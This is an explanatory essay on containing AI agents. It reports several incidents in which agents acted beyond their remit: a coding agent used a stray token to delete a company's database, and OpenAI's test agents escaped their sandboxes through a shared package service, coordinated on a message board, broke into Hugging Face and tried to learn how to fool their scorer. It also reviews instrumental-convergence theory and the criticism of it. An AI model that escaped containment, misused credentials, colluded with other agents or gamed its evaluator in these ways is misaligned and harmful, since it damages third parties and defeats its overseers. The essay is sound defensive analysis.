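# Designing infrastructure for AI agents that will use any route to their objective

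## The principle and the security terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps to complete a task. It can run programs, read files and call online services, and it decides the order of the steps. Companies use agents to write and repair software. AI developers and public institutes also have agents attack practice networks to learn what a criminal could do with the model. Whoever starts the agent gives it an objective, which is the result it has to achieve, and lets it choose much of the route.

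In the summer of 2026, three organisations that test AI models reported that their agents had attacked outsiders' systems. The agents did this unasked, because it seemed to bring their objective closer. An instrumental route is a course of action that an agent takes only because it seems to advance the objective. An adjacent system is a computer, service or account that has no part in the task but that the agent can reach. The design principle that follows from these cases is to assume that an agent will take an instrumental route through an adjacent system if one is open, and to close the route with a mechanism outside the model, so that protection does not depend on the model declining to take it.

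The same problem arose in everyday work at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. In late April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine job in a copy of the product that developers use to try out changes when it ran into a credential mismatch (a credential is a password, key or token that proves a right to use a system). According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, the agent searched the code without stopping to ask, found a token in a file unrelated to its job, and used it to delete a storage volume. This also deleted the company's live database. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports the founder's explanation that the company had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete production data.

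PocketOS would have avoided the loss if the agent had been more inclined to stop and ask, or if the token had worked only for web domains. Limiting the token works regardless of what the agent decides.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, puts the principle most compactly: "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". This wording comes from its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026 after agents in AISI's own tests had targeted real people online. The report assumes that a capable model may try to act beyond its remit, and that testers should therefore limit in advance how far it can get. This would be too pessimistic as a forecast for any single run, since most of AISI's runs went as intended, but it makes sense as a planning rule because a single bad run can cause harm.

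Khürt Williams (2026), in *An AI Didn't Get Jailbroken. It Got Resourceful*, had reached much the same position in July from a corporate security perspective. Williams asks designers to treat goal-seeking as the default. If compromising an adjacent system would improve the odds of success, the architecture has to make that path "physically unavailable". Williams also wants to separate capability from authority, so that a model can reason about a company's live systems without holding any credential or network path to them. The essay compares the model to an outside contractor, who may be skilled but still misunderstand what the client meant.

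Williams says the model in the OpenAI case did not malfunction at all, which is a stronger claim than the principle requires. OpenAI later called the agents' actions misaligned with their assigned tasks. A designer does not have to resolve this disagreement, because both views call for the same barrier.

### The parts of a sealed environment

Engineers usually run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent's code can affect. The model itself normally runs outside it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) describes an arrangement in which a program outside the sandbox sends in each command the model requests. The toolkit's guidance distinguishes three kinds of isolation: limits on the tools the model may use, protection of the host machine against code that breaks out of the sandbox, and control over what the agent can reach across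 the network. A sandbox can be secure in one of these respects but not in another. In AISI's 2026 tests, no agent tried to break out into the host, and none needed to, because the testers had deliberately left the internet connected.

Network isolation depends mainly on restricting outbound access, a machine's ability to open connections to other networks, including the internet. The standard method is default deny, a rule that blocks every connection or action except those that someone has expressly allowed. Unlike a list of forbidden destinations, default deny doesn't require anyone to think of every bad destination beforehand.

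Exceptions to a sandbox's isolation can create an indirect path, which is a way out through a permitted service with wider access. For example, an agent that builds software needs to install packages written by other people, so engineers let the sandbox reach a service that fetches them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this layout, in which some sandboxes had no internet access but could reach a shared package service that did.

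Such a path may be harmless as long as the service does only what its makers intended. A zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those responsible for fixing it, can change that without warning. No fix exists yet, and checking the system against a list of known flaws will not reveal it. The package service had a zero-day, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July. The flaw turned a narrow exception into a general connection to the internet.

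### How unavailable a route can be

Literally, "physically unavailable" means that there is no physical connection. Hardly any agent works under that condition, because an agent has to receive commands and return results. When AISI tested how much an agent called OpenClaw could learn about its surroundings, it at first blocked all external network access but left open the internal relays that connected the agent to language models. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred its operator's full name from details in its environment. Williams's remedies (default deny, short-lived credentials, a broker that checks each action) are also nearly all software. Another phrase in the essay, "structurally impossible", is closer to the intended meaning.

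The best way to separate an agent from an adjacent system is to leave nothing connecting them. No network link runs between them, directly or through a third machine, and the agent cannot reach any credential for the adjacent system. It then has no route to that system, however useful one would be to its objective. The remaining risk is that the designer has overlooked a link or a stray token.

More often a connection exists but a mechanism outside the model blocks it, such as when a firewall drops the traffic or a server rejects the credential. The model's choice still does not matter, so the route is unavailable in the proper sense. But it stays closed only if the mechanism is sound, and an agent skilled at finding software flaws may find one in it. By OpenAI's account of its incident, the test environment confined network access to installing packages through one internal service, and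 the agents got out through that permitted opening. Williams's description of the incident as "five days without a cage at all" is therefore not quite right. A default-deny rule with the same exception would have left the same opening.

The weakest way to restrict an agent is to leave a route open and rely on a sentence in the prompt that tells the agent not to use it or says that it does not exist. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which the prompt said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where they could search. The false statement itself did some harm, because it gave the models a reason to think that real companies' systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks that a clear description of what was in scope would probably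 have kept the models off the internet, and it may well be right. But the connection would still have been open, because wording can only change how often an agent tries a route.

The principle is to use one of the two stronger arrangements. The choice between them depends largely on how much losing its connection would limit the agent's work, since an agent without any connection cannot install software, look anything up or work on a shared project.

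### Why capability tests run with safeguards reduced

The three organisations' incidents happened in reduced-safeguard evaluations, which are capability tests run without the filters that protect the public version of a model. If a model fails to break into a practice network while its filters are on, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or a filter stopped it. The difference matters if an attacker later finds a way around the filter. OpenAI ran its test without the production classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions) to estimate the models' maximum ability. Anthropic also says that it wants to measure what the underlying model can do, and in a later post it calls reducing safeguards standard practice for cybersecurity evaluations.

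Testers vary in how many safeguards they remove. Anthropic's models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany a public release, but they kept their safety training. OpenAI's models also had reduced refusals, which made them more likely to carry out attacks. AISI had the developers' classifiers switched off and also gave the models internet access, reasoning that a capable human attacker would have it. The institute had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and admits it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved.

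Anthropic adds that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened. This is a fair reason not to treat the test incidents as a measure of how often public products misbehave. Without those safeguards, safety during a test depends on the model's own disposition, which the tester is still trying to find out, and on the environment around it. Anthropic also concludes that a test of this kind is safe only if the containment is adequate.

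### Older ideas behind the principle

The problem of containing an untrusted program is more than fifty years old. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure the program passes nothing back to its owner. The simplest sufficient rule is total isolation, which bars the program from calling any other. Lampson called this "quite impractical", because even ordinary requests to the operating system can carry information out.

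Lampson's replacement rule is transitivity. If a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the second program must also be confined. This is the classic statement of the problem with indirect paths. A package service that sandboxes can call and that has its own internet access is not confined, so the whole design depends on trusting the service's code.

Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, rather than a property of the program itself. It should hold for any program, so the designer does not need to know what the program is trying to do. The drawback is that some programs that work unconfined will not work under confinement.

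An agent needs a channel to act on an adjacent system, just as data needed one to leak out in the 1973 problem. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Williams likewise concedes that modern controls shrink the space an agent can search and make a way through harder to find, but do not prove that none exists.

If designers will probably miss some route, it matters how much an agent can do once it finds one. The principle of least privilege limits this by giving each program and user only the access the job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it in a list of design principles. The same list contains an early form of default deny, which is to decide access by what is permitted rather than by what is excluded. The PocketOS token clearly violated least privilege,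 because the job was editing web domains but the token could also be used to destroy the company's data.

Another difficulty with least privilege is that a program may need different access for two jobs and use one job's access for the other. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, on a commercial computer service. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the service's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

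Each permission was reasonable, but the compiler had authority from two sources, its own directory licence and the user's request, and could not indicate which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a kind of unforgeable ticket that identifies one object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for that file to give the compiler.

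Hardy's contribution is to tie a permission to a particular use. The idea needs some care when applied to agents, because a token left in a file is already a kind of ticket. The service that receives it checks that it is valid, but not how the holder got it or for what purpose. Tickets protect an adjacent system only if each one grants narrow access and the agent cannot obtain tickets meant for others.

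In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, applied Hardy's idea to language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The article calls them "inherently confusable" because a model enforces no boundary inside its prompt between the instructions it should follow and the material it should only read. Hardy could repair the compiler by separating its two authorities, but David C sees no equivalent repair inside a language model, and so advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, fixed rules outside the model that limit what the system can do. The article is concerned with outsiders who plant instructions in a document or an email. The PocketOS agent arrived at the deletion by itself, but a fixed limit on the token would have worked equally well in either case.

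## Why an agent pursuing an objective can be expected to use any route that helps

Researchers predicted that AI systems would take unrequested routes to their goals long before any system could work on a computer network by itself. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, even if their goals were harmless. It called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

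In a March 2008 talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro illustrated the argument with a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it acts to prevent that. Extra computing power and energy help with chess, as they do with almost any goal, so the robot tries to get them, including by breaking into other machines. The argument assumes only that the system picks the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, not that anyone programmed it to want to survive or own things.

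In a 2012 paper and a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the drives into the instrumental convergence thesis, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) recount in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. The thesis holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

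Bostrom wanted to make predictions about agents whose final goals nobody knows. A sandbox designer has an easier problem because the objective is written into the task. The designer only has to ask whether a particular route would help with that objective, which takes much simpler reasoning.

### The arithmetic of an extra option

Suppose an agent can choose among a set of routes A, and each route r has a value V(r), such as its probability of success. Someone then adds routes, which gives a larger set B containing everything in A. For an agent that always picks the best route,

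max V(r) over B ≥ max V(r) over A.

The best route in A is still available in B, so the agent can do at least as well in B as in A. It does better if one of the new routes beats all the old ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares base their theorems on the same observation, that resources only add to what an agent can do and so are "never detrimental".

The inequality assumes that a new route leaves the value of the old ones unchanged and that comparing routes takes no time or effort. The first assumption can fail because a negotiator who is visibly able to back down may get a worse deal, and the second because an agent may waste time on dead ends. Still, any reason a maximiser has to refuse an extra option must come from what it values, not merely from the option being extra.

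Suppose an agent has time for one attempt. The intended route succeeds 5% of the time, and using a credential that belongs to someone else would raise this to 60%. The agent declines to use the credential only if it values staying in bounds more than the 55 percentage points of success it would gain. "Values" here means only that staying in bounds carries some weight in whatever process selects the agent's actions. In other situations, the threshold is likewise the difference between the two routes' success rates.

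| Situation | Intended route | Borrowed credential | Value on staying in bounds needed to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 60% | More than 55 points |
| Easier task | 50% | 60% | More than 10 points |
| Impossible task | 0% | 60% | More than 60 points |
| Impossible task, poor route | 0% | 2% | More than 2 points |
| Credential with narrower rights | 5% | 10% | More than 5 points |
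| No credential within reach | 5% | 0% | None |

If no permitted route can complete the task, any other route with some chance of success is a better option unless something penalises it. The same can happen on a task that is merely hard if the agent has time for several attempts. Once the intended route has failed and the agent can't think of another permitted one, it is choosing between a 60% chance of success and no chance.

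Impossible tasks occur in practice, including in the 2026 tests. OpenAI described an early case in its 2024 system card for the o1 model (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). A fault in a security test had made the intended target unavailable, so the model could not solve the task as set. The model found a misconfigured service next to the test and used it to get the answer.

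The table leaves out the penalty for a failed attempt. In a series of essays on the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks four questions about an agent that might break its rules: how good its best permitted option is, how much it values what it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, and how much it dislikes trying and failing. In the starting case, suppose that the agent loses 50 points if the attempt fails. It fails 40% of the time, which takes 20 points off the expected gain and lowers the threshold from 55 to 35. In many sandboxes, however, an agent that fails loses only a little time.

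### What the formal models prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe divided into regions. At each step, their agent distributes its resources among the regions and picks an action in each one. Actions may require resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns each region's final state a utility, a number that expresses how good that state is, and follows the plan with the highest total utility. An adjacent system can be thought of as a region, and a credential stored there as a resource.

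Their first theorem concerns a region that does not affect the agent's utility. If the agent can extract resources there without a net loss of resources, at least one of its best plans does so. The second theorem adds the condition that these resources let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. Every best plan then extracts something from the region.

The third theorem covers an agent that cares about the region. Let Δu be the most that the region's state can matter to the agent, u the best result it can get elsewhere without outside resources, and U the result it can get with them. If U > u + Δu, every best plan still takes something from the region. With u at 5 points and U at 60, this condition holds when Δu is below 55 points, the same threshold as before.

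The mathematics is simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares say, but the theorems are useful because they define the exceptions exactly. An agent of this kind leaves a region alone if taking from it brings no net gain, or if it cares about the region enough to outweigh the gain. But the agent in the model always finds the best plan, however hard the search. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their results may have little bearing on which strategies a particular limited algorithm will find.

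Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tackle the case in which the objective is unknown. They work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on the state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. They define the power of a state s as

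POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the best total the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and E is the average over possible reward functions.

For example, suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state can never leave, so it collects the same reward forever, and the state's power is the average reward, 1/2. In a state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, it can settle on the better of two random rewards. The larger of two such rewards averages 2/3, so the second option adds 1/6 to the state's power.

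Turner and colleagues move from averages to individual objectives by taking a reward function and reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way. If the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, then under certain conditions on the environment, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the reassigned reward functions as the second. Shutdown offers a single future and continued operation usually offers several, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, this means staying alive, even for reward functions unrelated to the game's score.

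Turner and colleagues prove their theorem only for optimal policies in finite environments, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. The theorem is therefore of limited use to the designer of a sandbox, where breaking into an adjacent system might open up new options or might end the run. The simpler model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares is more useful when the objective and the route are known.

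### What the critics dispute

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) is the most detailed criticism of these theorems. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims: that certain things would help with many goals, and that many agents will pursue those things. The first may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, yet Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Applied to the worked example, the argument is that the agent may value staying in bounds at far more than 55 points, and no theorem shows otherwise.

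Thorstad makes a similar point about Benson-Tilsen and Soares. The agent in their model strips a region of resources if it gives that region little weight, but the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the designers. If designers give a large weight to the region where humans live, the same theorems imply that resources flow into it. Designers could also instruct an agent to ignore any act that humans would probably judge catastrophic. The theorems do not rule out such an instruction, though a trained model might not follow it.

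In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to how Turner and colleagues count the ways to assign values, because an agent acts on the values it has and reassigned versions of them have no influence on it. For example, someone might be able to either help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of ways to assign values so that a crime comes out best, but it does little to make a decently raised person more likely to have such values.

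Another of Thorstad's examples replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and in which it might count sheep. With enough states in the network, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would go there, the shutdown problem would have an easy solution. Thorstad finds it more plausible that they would treat Dreamland as another form of shutdown, which seems right. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

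The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has also examined instrumental convergence formally. According to Thorstad's summary, if one assumes little about the designers, the argument supports only a few intermediate aims: preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. It does not follow from these aims that an agent would disempower humans, and doing so could even reduce its options by leaving fewer others to interact with.

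These are strong objections to the claim Thorstad targets, that a wide range of AI systems would try to take control from humanity. They are weaker against the expectation that a coding agent will sometimes use a password it finds, because that is a far smaller violation and the designer does not need to average over unknown goals. But in both cases, nobody can work out from first principles how much an agent values staying in bounds.

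Thorstad's evidence that language models value it highly is weak. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. But a reply in a conversation reveals little about what an agent does several hours into a task with tools, and few of the harmful shortcuts real agents encounter are so obviously wrong, since the PocketOS agent, for example, only had to use a token in a file.

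A trained model may also not be a maximiser at all. Developers reward certain outputs during training, but that does not settle what the finished model computes to produce them. Turner, the lead author of the power theorem, has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites this argument as a general caution against reasoning from optimal policies to trained ones. The same paper reports that Krakovna and Kramar tried to connect the two in 2023 with a formal argument about learned goals, and concluded that an agent whose goal merely fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

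Carlsmith adds some practical conditions. The agent's planning has to drive its behaviour, and its search for plans has to include the forbidden one. The agent also needs enough time. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might not manage to break into extra computers, even if they would help.

The argument also applies to agents that don't strictly maximise. An agent that accepts any plan with at least an even chance of success would reject the intended route, which has a 5% chance, and accept the credential, which has a 60% chance. An agent that never compares probabilities and tries one idea after another until something works might also use the credential. The argument depends on the agent coming across the route and on nothing stopping it from trying.

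*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, 2026) measured how often agents show instrumental behaviour by giving ten models seven tasks in a command-line environment. Every task had an official workflow and a shortcut, and eight variants changed conditions such as the clarity of the instructions and whether the honest path was blocked. Instrumental behaviour was rare across the 1,680 runs, but it occurred in most of the models. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, and three of the tasks accounted for 84.9%.

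This is weak support for a prediction about agents in general, because so much depends on the model and the task. It also doesn't show that the models that behaved well will always do so, because the design allows an average of three runs for each combination of model, task and variant, too few to rule out something that happens once in a hundred runs.

Wiedermann-Möller scored what the agents did to the environment. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which studies models trained on tasks that a program can check, instead uses another language model to grade written answers from 0 to 1. One prompt asks the model being tested to include any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". This wording invites the behaviour it is meant to detect, so Wiedermann-Möller's records of actions are better evidence for a designer.

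### A design assumption and its costs

Someone who designs a sandbox can accept most of these criticisms and still close the route. Assuming that agents will take it is a design decision, like AISI's planning rule, and it can make sense even if they are expected to do so rarely. Suppose an agent takes an open route in one run out of a thousand. Over 1,000 independent runs, the chance that it does so at least once is about 63%, and over 5,000 runs, about 99%. A company that runs agents all day will reach these run counts quickly. Runs of the same model are not fully independent, so the true figures will differ, but the chance still rises with the number of runs.

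I think this reply answers Thorstad's main objections, which concern what most agents are likely to do. But people who use it tend to overestimate what it achieves, because a designer still has to estimate how likely misuse is. Closing a route costs money and disrupts work. Suppose that blocking a connection costs a team $20,000 a year and that misuse of the connection would cost $1 million. Blocking saves money on average if the chance of misuse is above 2% a year. A designer doesn't need a careful estimate for a live credential in a file that agents read every day, but does need one for a route that depends on several unlikely steps, even though the cautious assumption seemed to make such estimates unnecessary.

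The assumption also implies that no firewall is sufficient if the agent is skilled enough to find flaws in any software. The designer would then need the total isolation that Lampson called impractical. Choosing anything less means relying on a forecast of the agent's skill. Omohundro drew nearly the opposite design lesson from the same argument. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro said that an intelligent system would treat barriers to improving itself as problems to solve, that blocking every way around them was hopeless, and that designers should work on the system's goals instead. External barriers make sense for now because today's agents still fail to get past many of them, and designers will have to keep checking whether this remains true.

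Assuming the worst about an agent's motives can also lead designers to neglect easy ways to improve them. Carlsmith distinguishes option control, which shapes what an agent is able to do, from motivation control, which shapes what it values, and argues that discussions of AI safety dwell too much on the extreme form of each. Societies use both to prevent crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. The two also combine in the worked example, where narrowing the credential's rights lowers the threshold from 55 points to 5, which a model with quite imperfect training might clear. But training can also worsen a model's motives if it rewards the model for earning a good score by a means the designers did not intend (reward hacking).

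Finally, an agent keeps its objective when one route is closed. If the designer removes the credential but overlooks another route with a 20% chance of success, that route becomes the agent's best option, and the agent takes it unless it values staying in bounds at more than 15 points. Restrictions that get in the way of legitimate work can even give the agent more reason to go out of bounds. Suppose an agent with access to software packages completes a task 50% of the time, and exploiting an overlooked flaw would raise this to 60%, a gain of 10 points. If the designer then cuts off the packages and the intended route's success rate falls to 5%, exploiting the same flaw gains the agent 55 points. A designer who restricts an environment should therefore check that the agent can still do the task inside it.

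## OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face, July 2026: a sealed environment with one shared service

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. Many of these agents had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so almost any other route could look better than the intended one.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that researchers from four universities and institutes published in May 2026. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that in each task the model must turn a real flaw in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel, into a working attack. The model proves that the attack worked by retrieving a flag, a piece of data stored in the target. In the researchers' own trials, the best model, Claude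 Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. OpenAI ran the July test on its own machines, and the researchers had no part in it.

### The design and its exception

OpenAI started a separate environment for each run and controlled the environment's network connection separately from the code running inside it. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents doing some kinds of work could browse the web through a controlled cache, while others had no internet access. The ExploitGym agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach the shared package service, JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted on its own network.

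This amounted to default deny with one exception, and the default held at least once. On July 9, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service.

The service became an indirect path once agents found flaws that let them use it for more than fetching packages. It was also a channel between agents, because all the sandboxes used it and could see what it stored. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from the evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate. An agent could notice the others from the packages they had installed. OpenAI had also given the agents a shared credential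 for the service, and in May they used it to leave notes for each other without exploiting any flaw. A patch would not have closed that channel, because sandboxes that can all write to the same store are not isolated from one another, however well OpenAI seals each one.

### Three warnings before the break-in

Agents first wrote a file of their own to the shared service on April 20. On May 8, during a spreadsheet task, an attempt to get out of the sealed environment through the service failed. On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note there asking for a missing file that its task required. Other agents found such notes and added requests, until they were using the service as a message board. On May 26, agents reached the internet through the service.

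*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the next steps from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On June 11, OpenAI began training a new and highly persistent model, which could access the service and the notes earlier models had left there. On June 26, agents made themselves administrators of the service. By July 4 they were using it so heavily that it stopped working.

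By OpenAI's own account, its staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing went on |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
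| July 5 | Responders to the outage found that someone had gained administrator rights over the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7 |

The leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although colleagues had come across it twice. OpenAI has since conceded that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

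The repairs were sensible for an ordinary break-in. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service, restricted the kinds of requests agents could make and reported the flaw to JFrog. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board. On July 6, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new version failed.

But the rebuilt service could still reach the internet, served all the sandboxes and accepted some requests without a credential. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8. The responders had fixed the flaws they knew about, but the agents found others that were unknown to both OpenAI and JFrog. To close the route, OpenAI would have had to cut the service's own connection to the internet, perhaps by loading a fixed set of packages in advance, and some research would have suffered. OpenAI removed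 the service from this environment after July 20, as part of a wider rebuild.

### From the internet into Hugging Face

By the afternoon of July 8, the agents had a new message board, so anything one agent discovered was available to the rest. On July 9, they took over an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal was running without a login, and used it as their base outside OpenAI. Modal's own platform remained secure. On July 10, an agent found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

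According to OpenAI, the agents also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack. They used one account as a relay and one for storage, and only read from the other two.

Early on July 11, agents extracted credentials for other parts of Hugging Face's systems from a company server that processes user-uploaded datasets. That afternoon they ran their own commands on the server, and in under 13 hours they went from one such server to administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of computers managed as a unit.

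The weakness resembled the one at OpenAI. The dataset servers handled input from strangers and had much wider access than those strangers were supposed to have. Hugging Face could have limited the damage by giving the servers only the credentials needed to process datasets.

Hugging Face was also the first to notice the intrusion. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security signals, flagged it, and the company cut off the agents on July 13. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, it still did not know whose agents they were. Its investigators had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, which they could run on their own machines.

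On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator rights over a research cluster.

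On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. According to Willison, this is how OpenAI learned that its own test agents were the attacker. OpenAI disclosed this publicly the next day.

Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ because they measure from different starting points. The fullest record, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), counts about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13, according to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That period of roughly four and a half days includes preparation on other people's machines. The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, a distinction the company made clear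 only in a correction, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI's records are consistent with the shorter figure. They date the first disclosure of Hugging Face's secrets to 04:38 on July 11, just under 58 hours before the last recovered action. OpenAI's own loss of containment lasted more than eleven days, from the agents' return to the internet until the first move to stop them.

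### What the agents reached and what stopped them

By OpenAI's count, agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging platform. One agent changed a private code repository and proposed adopting its edit, but the change never went into the product.

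Customers were affected much less. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and it found no access to other customer content. The datasets' names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or to a related test called CyberGym. The agents also read some records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, or with the software it distributes.

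OpenAI first said on July 21 that the models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face's later reconstruction corrected this. According to *Hugging Face Breach*, a summary by the security company SOC Prime, the agents tried to connect to the main database but failed because it accepted connections only over private links and from approved addresses. The five datasets were in a smaller internal database.

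That failed attempt is the best evidence in the incident for using mechanisms outside the model. The agents held powerful credentials and were willing to use them, but a network rule still blocked them. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after they got in, and they might have found a way around the rule with more time.

Other controls did less well. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face refused 84 operations against its credential and key stores, but the agents still read one object that contained 136 keys. The company found no bulk extraction from its databases, but this does not prove that none took place, because all its negative findings depend on the machines and logs it examined.

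### Unsolved tasks and a mistaken idea about the scorer

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or about 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Dividing each share by the number of tasks behind it gives

(93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some OpenAI model had solved.

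Time may explain part of this difference. An agent stops working once it solves its task, while one that cannot solve it may carry on and have longer to find the board. OpenAI found that agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to take part, and it had let some of them reason far more than its public products allow. The "never solved" tasks were not necessarily impossible, though ExploitGym had warned that some might be. Either way, OpenAI had given very hard tasks to persistent agents with, in its own description, no safe exit.

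METR's evidence suggests that most of the agents could already produce the answers before they went to Hugging Face, although both companies at first thought they had gone there to get them. Within hours of setting up the July board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

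The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent got its flag, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

This makes the designer's job harder than it was in the worked example, where the designer only had to ask whether a route would help with the objective. Hugging Face would not have helped the agents pass the test, so a list of systems useful for passing it would have left Hugging Face out. The agents went there because they believed something false about the scorer and guessed that they could find out more there. Default deny handles this better than a list of tempting targets because it works whether or not the agent's reasons are good.

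### How the attack drew in about 700 agents

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. METR estimates that about 1,200 used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR tracked 533 agents that were already established on the board when the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon took part.

Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and had never meant to release. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model in the test. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often OpenAI's customers would see such behaviour.

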